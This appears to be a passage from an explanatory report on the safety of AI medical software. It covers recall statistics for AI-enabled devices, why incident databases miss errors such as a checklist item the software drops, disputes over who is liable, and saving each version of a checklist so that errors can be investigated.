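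The study's best-known result is that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, but only about 3.4% of all the devices had a first recall that soon. The researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault could be counted several times.

The 43.4% is about double the figure for all devices cleared the same way, but the real difference may be smaller. Many of the AI devices were new when the study ended in November 2024, and a device cleared that year could only have had an early recall. The comparison figure comes from devices cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, which probably had more time for late recalls.

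In one study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports asking for better evidence before sale, although companies that skip validation may differ in other ways that affect recalls. The study does not show whether the AI part of each device caused its recall.

Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls. If a vendor fixed a checklist by changing "dapagliflozin" to "all other drugs in the same family", the fault might never appear in such a study. Exempt software would not appear either, because it is not a device.

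### Why a missing question is rarely reported

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times people used the tool. Incident databases usually lack the second number and include only some of the errors:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported.

We can't calculate a tool's error rate from incident reports without knowing what share of errors people notice and report. For example, 100 reports after 100,000 uses would mean an error rate of 1% if people notice and report one error in ten, but 10% if they notice and report one in 100.

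A dropped checklist item is especially unlikely to lead to a report. In the running example, the tool misses 30 difficult airways among 10,000 patients. Suppose three of those 30 patients are injured. For each injury, someone would have to realize that the airway question was missing, suspect the software and file a report. If each step happened half the time, the 10,000 operations would produce an average of about 0.4 reports. Staff would more likely record an unexpected difficult airway, which can also happen with a fixed checklist. The other 27 cases would probably not appear in an incident database.

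False warnings are easier to notice, but a team that quickly dismisses one has little reason to report it, so a lack of reports does not show that an adaptive checklist is safe.

### Who is liable?

In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) asks whether the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer or programmer is accountable when AI contributes to harm, and calls for standards that settle responsibility before patients are harmed. The article deals mainly with robotic and remote surgery. It appeared in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* but gives Jacobs's own view, not the College's policy.

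Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. The lawsuits were unresolved when Reuters published its report. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it, so even which company is responsible can be disputed.

Several parties could share the blame for a checklist error. A vendor might have written a bad rule, a hospital might have set the cut-off too high, and an anesthetist might have skipped an examination that a careful colleague would have done. FDA's exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians use their own judgment, but it does not establish who is liable when that judgment fails. Making clinicians fully responsible might not prevent the error, since Liu and Wu found that telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy.

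An investigator would need to know what the team saw. TraceBook's two hospitals kept changing their rules after installation, so running the software again a year later might produce a different list. A hospital should therefore save each list as the team saw it, together with the items the software hid, the data it used and the version of the rules or model.
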